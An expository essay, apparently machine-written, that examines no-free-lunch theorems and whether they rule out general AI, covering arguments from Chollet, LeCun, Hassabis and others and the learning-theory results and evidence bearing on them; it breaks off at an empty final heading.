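# How well no-free-lunch arguments against general intelligence have held up

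## The arguments against general intelligence

No-free-lunch arguments against general intelligence conclude either that nobody can build a single AI system that is good at everything, or that such a system would do worse at each task than a system built for that task. The name comes from a group of theorems about learning and search. Supporters also draw on evolutionary biology, the limited size of any real machine, and cases where training a system in one skill damages another. They usually direct these arguments at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions. Most describe a machine that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual work that humans do.

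A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes in examples and produces a rule for handling new cases. Given ten thousand emails that people have sorted, it might produce a spam filter, which is a trained model. A generalist is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated kinds of task, such as a chatbot that drafts contracts, repairs programs and explains blood tests. A specialist is a model or system that its makers trained, designed or adapted for one kind of task. Chess engines are specialists, and so is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

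A no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, weighted equally. Any method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

No-free-lunch arguments start from the performance a system gives up to be general, but some people who think AGI is impossible argue on other grounds. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay from October 2026, defends the impossibility claim by attacking the arguments that a computer can in principle do whatever a physical brain does and that rising benchmark scores show general ability arriving.

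### Minds as collections of specialists

Psychologists were arguing about that trade-off well before the current dispute over AI. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) disagreed with colleagues who saw the human mind as one general-purpose learner. They pointed out that natural selection produced a heart to pump blood and a liver to deal with poisons, not one organ for both jobs. They argued that when two problems have different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will usually beat one general mechanism, and so a jack of all trades is "necessarily a master of none". Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to a leopard by climbing a tree, to an eagle by looking up or diving into the bushes, and to a snake by standing up and searching the grass. With only one alarm call, a listener would not know which response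 to make.

They added three reasons why a purely general mind could not have evolved. First, success means different things in different parts of life. Avoiding relatives is useful when choosing a mate, but favouring them is useful when someone needs help, so no one measure of error can teach both behaviours. Second, some facts that matter for survival, such as the long-run effects of inbreeding, can't be observed within one lifetime, and only selection over many generations can adapt behaviour to them. Third, a learner with no built-in knowledge has to weigh every option it can define, and the number of options grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

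These arguments are persuasive against a blank slate but weaker against generality itself. Cosmides and Tooby allowed that some mental mechanisms may be general, provided specialised ones surround them. They also dismissed as irrelevant the possibility that a general design could solve new problems, because selection acts only on problems that ancestors met. That is right about evolution, but an engineer may want a machine that solves new problems. The point about a single lifetime also does not apply to a model whose training data records the experience of millions of people. Within psychology, *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* similarly criticises evolutionary psychologists for granting that general mechanisms might exist but never analysing what they are for.

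### The theorem enters the AI debate

In 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay argues against a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Part of Chollet's case was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", which he took the no-free-lunch theorem to establish as fact. He argued that intelligence is always specialised, whether in an octopus, a human, or the AI of the time, which played Go or sorted images into known categories. He suggested that a newborn human brain put into an octopus's body might not last more than a few days, since it expects hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted these passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the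 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He answered that the real universe has patterns which most possible universes lack.

Chollet's description of existing AI was fair in 2017, but it is now out of date because companies sell models that do far more than one thing. The no-free-lunch theorem he cites is still true, so it can fail as evidence against general intelligence only if it turns out not to apply.

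Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, defended a more careful version of the argument in a 2022 interview. He agreed that the theorem rules out a system that is good at every possible task, but said that many of those tasks are bizarre ones nobody wants done, and that there is no such mathematical proof for the tasks people care about. His case therefore rested mostly on experiments rather than the theorem. He looked at transfer, the effect of training on one task on performance at another, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Language models transferred well to other language tasks. Gato, a DeepMind model that played games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm with one network, still seemed to Richards to gain more from training within a domain than from training on everything. He expected separate systems for scientific discovery,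 robots and conversation, with no single system doing it all. He also counted humans as proof that a good deal of generality is possible, and did not rule out machines more general than humans.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's best-known AI researcher, reached the same conclusion by a different route. In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer", arguing that human intelligence is itself quite specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast that December that the concept makes no sense, since people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and that human generality is "simply an illusion".

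Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007, is the ability to act well across all computable environments. Hassabis considered an architecture general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models both qualify because both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He accepted that no free lunch applies in practice, since a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning.

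According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said that under real constraints it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

The counting is correct. A rule that answers yes or no for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no inputs has to settle 2^100 cases, roughly 10^30, and an arbitrary rule of that kind takes as many bits to write down. No brain or computer has room for that, and almost all such rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody has a use for. Because the limit applies to every finite object, it is a poor way to show that humans in particular are narrow.

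### The case for specialisation in full

Two months later LeCun and three co-authors published the most developed statement of the position. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A useful definition of AGI has to describe something people could build, use the word "general" consistently, and allow them to measure progress.
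2. Definitions that cover every computable task describe something nobody can build, because of the no-free-lunch theorem and because energy is finite.
3. Definitions that take humans as the standard are inconsistent, because humans are good only at the tasks that mattered for their survival.
4. Definitions that list what a system must be able to do give no workable measure, because the list never ends.
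5. Limited resources favour specialists anyway, so the field should aim at fast adaptation and stop aiming at generality.

The overall argument depends heavily on the energy argument in its second step. An approach that divides a finite energy budget among finitely many tasks should beat one that divides the same budget among infinitely many, because each task's share, E/n for a budget E and n tasks, approaches zero as n grows. Goldfeder and colleagues present this as another way of stating the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. The theorem doesn't involve a budget, so it would hold even for a machine with unlimited power. Each task's share of a finite budget would also still shrink if one learning method beat all others.

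The division also assumes that the generalist's total budget is no bigger than one specialist's, and that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the next. Suppose instead that each of 100 tasks comes with 10 units of budget, and that all of them need the same 6 units of groundwork, such as learning to read. A specialist uses 6 units on the groundwork and has 4 left for its own task. A generalist that pools all the budgets has 1,000 units, does the groundwork once, and has 9.94 units left for each task. These numbers are invented, and real tasks may share far less, but how much they share has to be measured and can't be derived from the limit at infinity. That limit also doesn't apply to every definition that Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible. One of these, from researchers at Google DeepMind, requires human-level performance or better over a wide but finite range of tasks.

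Goldfeder and colleagues offer more evidence for the fifth step. Organisms suited to many environments never have the ideal traits for any one of them. Planning problems become intractable in the worst case unless the planner restricts the situations it has to handle. Training on several tasks at once can produce negative transfer, where learning one task hurts performance on another. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, networks in which a learned router sends each input through only some of the parts. Goldfeder and colleagues read this design as an admission that uniform generality does not work.

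Their favourite example is an AI that folds both proteins and laundry. They think it highly unlikely that such a system would beat a protein specialist at proteins or a laundry specialist at laundry, and they cite AlphaFold as an example of what focus achieves. They say this is consistent with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. In their view, engineers may come to need less knowledge of proteins but will still do better by training on proteins alone. They add an important qualification, that the combined system will fall short "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by routing.

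In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They leave "useful" undefined. They measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills. They think the likeliest path is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, combined with world models, which let a system simulate the results of an action before taking it. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would satisfy many people who talk about AGI, so the paper disagrees with them much more about the word "general" and the design of the system than about how powerful the result would be.

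Goldfeder and colleagues also reply to Hassabis that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in his sense, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. They argue that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The reply is partly fair, since "given enough time and memory" sets aside the very limits in dispute. But Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems must specialise somewhat. No experiment will settle the remaining question of whether a creature that can take up medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics deserves to be called general.

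### What chess shows

Both sides use chess to make their case. LeCun says humans "suck" at it because they lack the memory to search broadly through possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult. Hassabis, on the other side, finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

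Carlsen's inferiority to computers is evidence about how good a human can become at one activity, but not about how many activities a human can learn. On the second question, chess supports Hassabis. Cosmides and Tooby, who wanted to show that the mind is specialised, effectively listed chess among the things human minds were not designed to do, and called performance at such tasks "generally poor and uneven". Yet people do learn chess, using mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

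Hassabis's reply also has a weakness. People invented chess to suit people, and a game that nobody could follow would never have caught on, so humans' ability to play it is partly a selection effect. Science and aircraft are better examples because the problems they involve come from nature.

### Five claims and how to test them

The writers above make at least five different claims, often within a page of each other.

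The theorem argument is that the no-free-lunch theorems themselves rule out general intelligence. Chollet made it outright in 2017, and Goldfeder and colleagues make it against definitions of general intelligence with unlimited scope. Observations can't refute the theorems, but they can be evidence about whether the theorems apply to real problems. If real problems were an even sample of all possible problems, there would be no reason to expect a method that did well on text to also do well on images or protein sequences. If one method kept outperforming others across unrelated real tasks, that would show that the sample is far from even, and the theorems would then have little relevance to the machines people build.

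According to the capacity argument, the more tasks a finite model covers, the worse it must do each one. The natural test is to add tasks while holding the model's size fixed. If the argument is right, scores on the original tasks should fall, and a larger model should be able to take on more tasks before its scores fall. Steady or rising scores would count against the argument, although a model with spare capacity might show no loss at first. The loss could also be real but too small to matter.

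Goldfeder and colleagues conflate the capacity argument with the interference argument, which claims that training on one task damages performance on others. Making a model bigger should ease limits on capacity, but it need not help when two tasks push the same parameters in opposite directions. If interference is a serious barrier, even large models should perform worse when trained on tasks together than when trained on them separately. Widespread positive transfer would count against the interference argument, as would a minor change in training that removed the damage.

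The specialist-advantage claim is that the best specialist will beat the best generalist on any given task. A single task on which a generalist beats every specialist refutes it, though testing the weaker claim that specialists usually win would require comparisons on many tasks. The difficulty is deciding which systems count as specialists. A company that trains a generalist further on one job has made a specialist, so the generalist's own strengths can end up counting as evidence for the claim. And if a router inside a network counts as recovered specialisation, then a single model that beat AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and also did household chores could be taken to confirm the claim. To keep the claim testable, one trained model that handles many unrelated tasks has to count as a generalist, whatever its internal structure.

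The last argument is the human-limits argument, LeCun's claim that human intelligence is itself specialised, so that "general" describes nothing real. If he is right, people should do badly at tasks far from ancestral life, and their test scores in unrelated fields should be only weakly correlated. Very little follows about machines whether he is right or wrong. If humans are specialists, then a machine that matched them across their whole range would be a specialist in the same sense, and just as consequential. Goldfeder and colleagues partly make this point when they remark that humanity is quite useful without being general.

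The arguments against general intelligence are separate, so one can fail while another holds. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from August 2014, called the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments when most would do. It then raised the possibility that generalists might be "pitifully inadequate" beside specialists anyway. Its model scores three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) from 0 to 100 and multiplies the scores to get a system's overall power. If designs with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided design wins even though multiplying penalizes low scores. Wiring two such specialists together might not help either. If the combined system scores only (21, 21, 5), its power is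 2,205, less than that of one specialist alone. The writer made these figures up and remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. But the model assumes only that raising one ability very high takes no more effort than raising three abilities a little, so it doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

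## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and what they assume

The theorem argument relies on two results from the 1990s, one about learning from examples and one about search. In both, every method gets the same average score over all possible problems. The proofs are correct, and the main idea can be explained in a few lines, but people dispute whether that average matters for the problems anyone will meet in practice.

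### The theorem for learning

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared any two learning algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data. He left out the training cases because they are easy to memorise. Loosely speaking, each algorithm makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of possible problems.

The result applies even to absurd methods. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose among algorithms, holds back some of the training data and picks the algorithm that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert showed that the two do equally well on average over all possible problems.

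Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone gets oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from the previous mornings whether it will be tasty. Three mornings can produce eight sequences of tasty and not tasty. A prediction method specifies one guess for the first morning, one for each of the two possible pasts on the second, and one for each of the four possible pasts on the third, so there are seven guesses and 2^7 = 128 methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one of the eight sequences, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If the sequences are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, so expecting tomorrow's oatmeal to be like today's works no better than expecting the opposite.

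Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general case by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs for each. A problem is a rule that assigns one output to every input, so there are k^n possible problems. The learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs. The other n − m outputs could be anything, which leaves k^(n−m) rules that fit the data. If the learner guesses the output for an unseen input, fixing that output leaves n − m − 1 free, so exactly k^(n−m−1) of the remaining rules agree with the guess, whatever it is. Each guess is therefore right under 1/k of the rules that fit, however the learner processes the data.

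In their worked example, the inputs and outputs are both the numbers from 0 to 18, so n = k = 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Most people would guess 0, on the theory that every number goes to itself. But 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. Of these, 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send it to each of the other 18 numbers.

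One of the rules that sends 0 to 9 is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps around after 18, as a clock's does after 12. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the rule gives back the input. At 0 the brackets multiply to −352, which is 9 in this arithmetic.

The rule f₂ looks rigged, but the standard statistical defence against rigged rules, choosing from a small family of candidates, doesn't necessarily exclude it. A rule from a small family that fits the data is less likely to fit by luck. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a family of 19 × 19 = 361 rules that includes the obvious one, f₁(x) = x, but the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form a family of the same size that includes f₂. A learner who uses the lines succeeds if the truth is f₁ and fails if it is f₂, and the reverse holds for a learner who uses the cubics. Choosing the polynomial with the lowest degree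 isn't safe either, because it does terribly on the rule that sends 0–9 to 0 and 10–18 to 10, which is also very easy to describe.

People choose f₁ over f₂ because of an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others that fit equally well. Animals have inductive biases too. In an example from Ben David (2024), rats that fall sick after eating consider the taste and smell of the food as possible causes but ignore the noises they heard during the meal. They could not learn which food to avoid if they treated every coincidence alike.

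### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding result for search. In a search problem the aim is to find the best of many candidates, such as the shortest delivery route, by trying them out. Write f for the function that gives each candidate its score, a for the search method, m for the number of candidates it tries, and d for the list of scores it finds. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

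Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂).

The chance of getting a particular list of scores, summed over every possible scoring function, is the same for every method. Wolpert and Macready measured success by the list of scores alone, so all methods do equally well on average. If every possible landscape counts equally, walking uphill is no better a way to find the highest point than walking downhill or picking spots at random, because the heights a searcher has seen carry no information about the heights elsewhere.

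### The textbook version

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, has a weaker theorem that doesn't average over tasks. NTUA's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* give the full statement. The theorem covers any algorithm that learns to answer yes or no from m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm, there is a task that some rule answers perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a rule that is wrong at least one time in eight.

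The fractions one eighth and one seventh come from a short argument. If the task has only 2m inputs, the learner's m examples cover at most half of them. Averaged over all ways of labelling the inputs, the learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong, which is at least a quarter of the total. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average. Lecture notes from UBC turn the expected error of a quarter into a probability. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, one that averages at least a quarter must be above one eighth at least a seventh of the time. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote the proof in a form that a computer can check, so there is little reason to worry about a mistake in the reasoning.

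The textbook theorem makes no assumption about how often each task comes up, but it also proves much less. It shows that every learner fails on some task that another learner could do. This rules out a machine that can learn anything from limited data. It doesn't establish how often the tasks a learner fails on occur, or whether any of them are useful.

### The premise that all problems count equally

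Wolpert's theorem implies a limit on real machines only if real problems are like an even sample of all possible problems. In the oatmeal example, always predicting "tasty" and always predicting "not tasty" tie when all eight sequences are equally likely. Suppose instead that three tasty mornings in a row has half the probability, and the other seven sequences share the rest equally. Then always predicting "tasty" is wrong 29% of the time, and always predicting "not tasty" is wrong 71% of the time.

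The even weighting is also a stranger assumption than it sounds. A person who gave equal probability to every sequence of coin flips would see a thousand heads in a row and still put the chance of another at 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early critique by Rao and colleagues, who described a world that fits this assumption as one "in which learning is impossible", and they agree that a theorem about such a world can't have much significance for comparing learners. The theorems still hold under some uneven weightings that keep a certain symmetry, so a critic has to show not only that some problems are more common than others, but that a learner can use the difference.

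The assumption that all problems are equally likely rules out successful specialists as well as generalists. Under that assumption, AlphaFold would do no better than random guessing, because known protein shapes would carry no information about the others. Someone using the theorem to argue for specialists could reply that AlphaFold works because proteins follow regular patterns. That is correct, but it abandons the assumption. They would then need to show that the patterns in proteins, language, images and household chores have too little in common for one learner to exploit them all. That might be true, but the theorems don't support it.

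### What real data look like

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested how far real data are from a uniform random sample of all possible data. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. Almost all possible data cannot be shortened much this way. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 100, that limit is about 1 in 10^30.

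The labels in real datasets can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the correct label for each item in a dataset. They then used the predictions to store the labels compactly, since a label takes few bits to record when the network gives it a high probability. Even with the compressed network and the decompression software included, the total was far smaller than the plain list of labels for most of the tables of data they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures. If every possible set of labels were equally likely, the labels would essentially never compress like this.

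They also proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that puts complexity at the centre. Score a classifier with a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits whenever it gives probability p to the correct label. With C possible labels, pure guessing costs log₂ C bits per item. Now let the labels of n items be random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has an average penalty of at least

log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log(1/δ) + c)/n,

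where K is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a small constant. The reason is that a short classifier which predicted the labels well would also be a short description of them, and random labels almost never have one. For example, a classifier that takes a million bits to write down can't average much below 0.99 bits per item on 100 million random yes-or-no labels, and guessing scores exactly 1. The theorem makes learning impossible on incompressible data and puts no such barrier in front of a learner whose data compress.

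Compression shows that each dataset has a pattern, but not that different datasets have the same kind of pattern. To test that, Goldblum and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and which links people click on. Each column became one pixel. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in these tables are not. The networks still predicted well on new rows. A mathematical limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual error. The networks' bias towards simple rules therefore accounts for nearly all of their success on data other than images.

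Language models also favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. To test whether this bias came only from human writing, which is full of regular sequences, they also generated strings of ten symbols using the earlier and smaller GPT-2 with random parameters, before any training. Strings that repeated a short pattern came out exponentially more often than irregular ones, and training strengthened this tendency.

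These experiments are good evidence against the even weighting. An untrained model's guesses about the next symbol must be right exactly half the time when averaged over all ten-symbol strings, yet Goldblum and colleagues found that it could complete the simple strings, which are the kind people care about. The experiments are weaker evidence about how good a generalist can be. An image network that beats guessing on airline delays may still do worse than a method designed for tables, and repeating a short pattern is a very basic kind of simplicity.

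Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the conclusion, often drawn from the theorems, that an expert must choose a suitable method for each new problem. Suppose a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. With probability above 99%, the winner's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. This guarantee assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones, so it shows that software can choose a method for a given source of data, but not that the method will work on data from a different source.

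They also combined two image networks: GoogLeNet, which did better on small training sets, and a vision transformer, which did better on large ones. With a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the data required a more flexible model, the combination matched the better network in both cases. The added flexibility hardly reduced accuracy, although the combined system had to run both networks.

### How much a broad learner loses to a narrow one

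In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and said that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then explains the point in more detail, using the example of coins that may be biased.

One predictor is a specialist that always gives heads a 73% chance. The other follows Laplace's rule of succession, which uses no prior information about the coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will probably be somewhere near 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred.

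Over 200 flips of the 73% coin, the specialist's expected penalty is about 168 bits. The penalty for Laplace's rule is about 3 bits higher, a difference of less than 2%. Over 1,000 flips, the gap is about 4 bits in 842, or half a percent. If the coin instead lands heads 7% of the time, the expected penalty for Laplace's rule over 200 flips is less than 4 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the true figure in advance, while the 73% specialist's is about 285 bits higher.

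The theorem still applies to Laplace's rule. On a perfectly fair coin, the rule does about 3 bits worse over 200 flips than a predictor that always says 50%. This small loss is the tradeoff for being able to learn any bias at all, and Yudkowsky describes this sort of tradeoff as "not all that expensive".

Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If a coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every flip. Yudkowsky concludes that predictors form a rough order from narrow to general, with the fixed 73% at the bottom, then Laplace's rule, then humans. This order makes sense only relative to the kinds of pattern the real world tends to produce, but people use predictors in that world.

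The same distinction applies to Chollet's thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body. The parts of the brain that control movement might be like the predictor stuck at 73%, unable to learn anything else. Or they might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already on record, and start with the wrong expectations but then correct them. Both have an inductive bias, but only a brain of the first kind could never learn to use eight arms. Humans are narrow in the way Chollet meant only if their biases are of the first kind, and the theorem can't show whether they are.

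Predicting a coin requires learning only one number, so it is a very favourable case for the broad learner. Ebtekar and colleagues give a formula that covers harder cases. The learner can use any collection of predictors. It gives each one a starting weight and averages their predictions, shifting the weights towards the predictors that do well. On any data, the average does worse than predictor i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits in total, where wᵢ is that predictor's starting weight. If the predictors start with equal weights, this gap is at most 10 bits for a thousand predictors and 20 bits for a million, however long the data continue, but the learner has to run every predictor to compute the average.

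### Which bias, and who says so?

A sceptic does better to accept that real problems may well have patterns than to insist on the even weighting. A learner still needs an inductive bias that suits those patterns, and it is hard to see how to justify choosing one. The theorem also applies to choosing a bias because it worked in the past, as simple explanations have, since learning from past problems which bias to use is itself a learning problem.

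Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by repeating the counting argument for sequences of problems. Suppose a learner has met m problems and learned the complete answer to each. The next problem could be any of the k^n possible rules, and each rule comes next in the same number of the sequences that begin with those m problems. So a perfect record carries no information about the next problem unless the learner already assumes that later problems resemble earlier ones.

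The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule from the example with 19 numbers. A creature survives a day if its rule gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation samples all rules evenly, three days of selection leave only creatures whose rules are right for 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day they face a new number, and only 1 in 19 of them survives, the same as if no selection had happened.

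Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point about weightings. If one method beats another under some ways of weighting problems, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Pointing out that problems in the real world aren't evenly weighted therefore doesn't justify any particular algorithm. In his example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but there are as many possible universes in which Jones starts to win as universes in which Smith keeps winning, even if Jones's algorithm searches at random. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the argument beyond the theorems. In its account, any procedure for deciding whether a way of setting up a problem is adequate has its own way of setting up problems, which needs justifying in turn. The paper traces this regress to David Hume,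 who argued in the eighteenth century that past experience can't prove the future will be like the past.

This reply does establish that nobody can define generality without reference to some class of problems. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds a formal definition on that basis. To call a system an AGI, one has to specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and how much computing, memory, data and time the system may use. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, by shifting probability onto tasks that it fails. If "small" means that little of the probability moves, the system's average score changes little. With scores between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability can lower the average by at most 0.01. The status can still change because the definition has a pass mark,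 and a system just above it can drop just below. A bigger drop is possible if "small" means that every task changes slightly, for instance through rewording, but then one has to measure how much a system loses.

Most people who talk about general intelligence already have a class of problems in mind, such as the work that humans do for a living. They can accept Majumdar's definition and still ask how wide a class one system can handle. The regress also applies to specialists as much as to generalists. If past success gives no reason to expect a language model to do well on new tasks, it gives no reason to expect AlphaFold to do well on new proteins. People who trust AlphaFold already assume that the future will be like the past in some respects. Given that assumption, only evidence about particular tasks can show whether the regularities that matter hold across many kinds of tasks or only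 for proteins.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question the regress. Wolpert holds that users of an algorithm must show that the world suits it before they can claim a formal justification. They answer that Wolpert himself should justify spreading probability evenly over possible worlds, or even assigning probabilities to worlds at all, and that he hasn't. Without the even weighting, the remaining result is that no algorithm that works from data alone can do well wherever some other such algorithm does. This is close to the textbook theorem.

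They add that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers plausible for the job. The fair test is whether the algorithm makes the best use of the data given that model, and learning theory can prove that some do. That is enough to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation without proving anything about the universe as a whole. However, this justification is relative to the chosen model. Choosing the model is still the hard part, and a very general system would need one that covers a great deal.

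### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the most ambitious proposal for such a model in 1964. Solomonoff induction applies the averaging method from the coin example to a collection of every possible computer program. A program of length L bits gets a starting weight of about 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then shifts weight towards programs that predict the data well. It can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program generates, whether in coin flips, grammar or planetary orbits. The formula for averages implies that the method's total penalty exceeds that of any program by no more than roughly the program's length in bits.

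Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), present this as proof that general learning is possible. The method assumes that the world has some structure a program can capture, but it doesn't require anyone to specify the kind in advance. They object that the no-free-lunch theorems treat structure as irrelevant and so make general intelligence look futile, which contradicts experience.

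The first of three large difficulties is that nobody can run Solomonoff's method. Running it would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever without producing any more, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this for every program. Approximations don't fully avoid the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for any predictor a computer can run, there is another that takes about the same time and confidently makes the opposite predictions. On some data, the first predictor falls behind the second without limit. No working machine can therefore be universal in Solomonoff's sense, and the sceptics are right to that extent.

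The second difficulty matters more when comparing Solomonoff induction with specialists. The guarantee allows it to do worse than a rival program by as many bits as the program is long, and a specialist can be a very long program. Suppose a protein predictor comes with ten megabytes of chemistry and past results, about 80 million bits. Solomonoff induction could then do up to 80 million bits worse without violating the guarantee, which makes the guarantee useless to someone with only a million bits of data to predict. A specialist that starts with a lot of relevant knowledge can therefore stay ahead of a universal learner that starts with none over any realistic amount of data.

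Ebtekar and colleagues respond by letting the universal learner's programs read a store of all the information available to whoever is making the prediction, such as a copy of the internet. A program no longer has to contain what it can find there. The full text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of letters to write out, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has the play. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can beat this learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that isn't in the store. So a specialist's advantage nearly disappears if it comes from knowledge the generalist could also look up, but it can remain if that knowledge is private. The theorem gives the learner unlimited time to search its store, which real systems never have.

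The third difficulty is that the method's preference for short programs also needs a justification. Length depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that with a suitable choice of language, any preference can count as a preference for simplicity, including one for f₂ over f₁. They name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg among the writers who reject the claim that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard for reasoning from data. Wolpert is also unconvinced by attempts to use the preference for short programs to refute the no-free-lunch theorems. In his view, they just assume a weighting of problems that favours short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under it, a result consistent with the theorems.

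Ebtekar and colleagues accept most of this. They raise it against Goldblum and colleagues, whose case for simplicity rests on its past success and so runs into the regress. They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. The learner should favour predictors it could find with the information it has, because there is no point in regretting a predictor that nobody could have found. They concede that this guarantees only that no realistic alternative would have done much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. They also regard the evidence that today's AI systems approximate Solomonoff induction as preliminary. Some of it comes from Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on the output of random programs and got it to imitate the method within a time limit.

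This argument is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. It identifies a bias under which very broad learning would be possible. Like every bias, this one relies on an assumption about the world, but the assumption is less specific than any a specialist has to make.

### What Wolpert takes from the theorems

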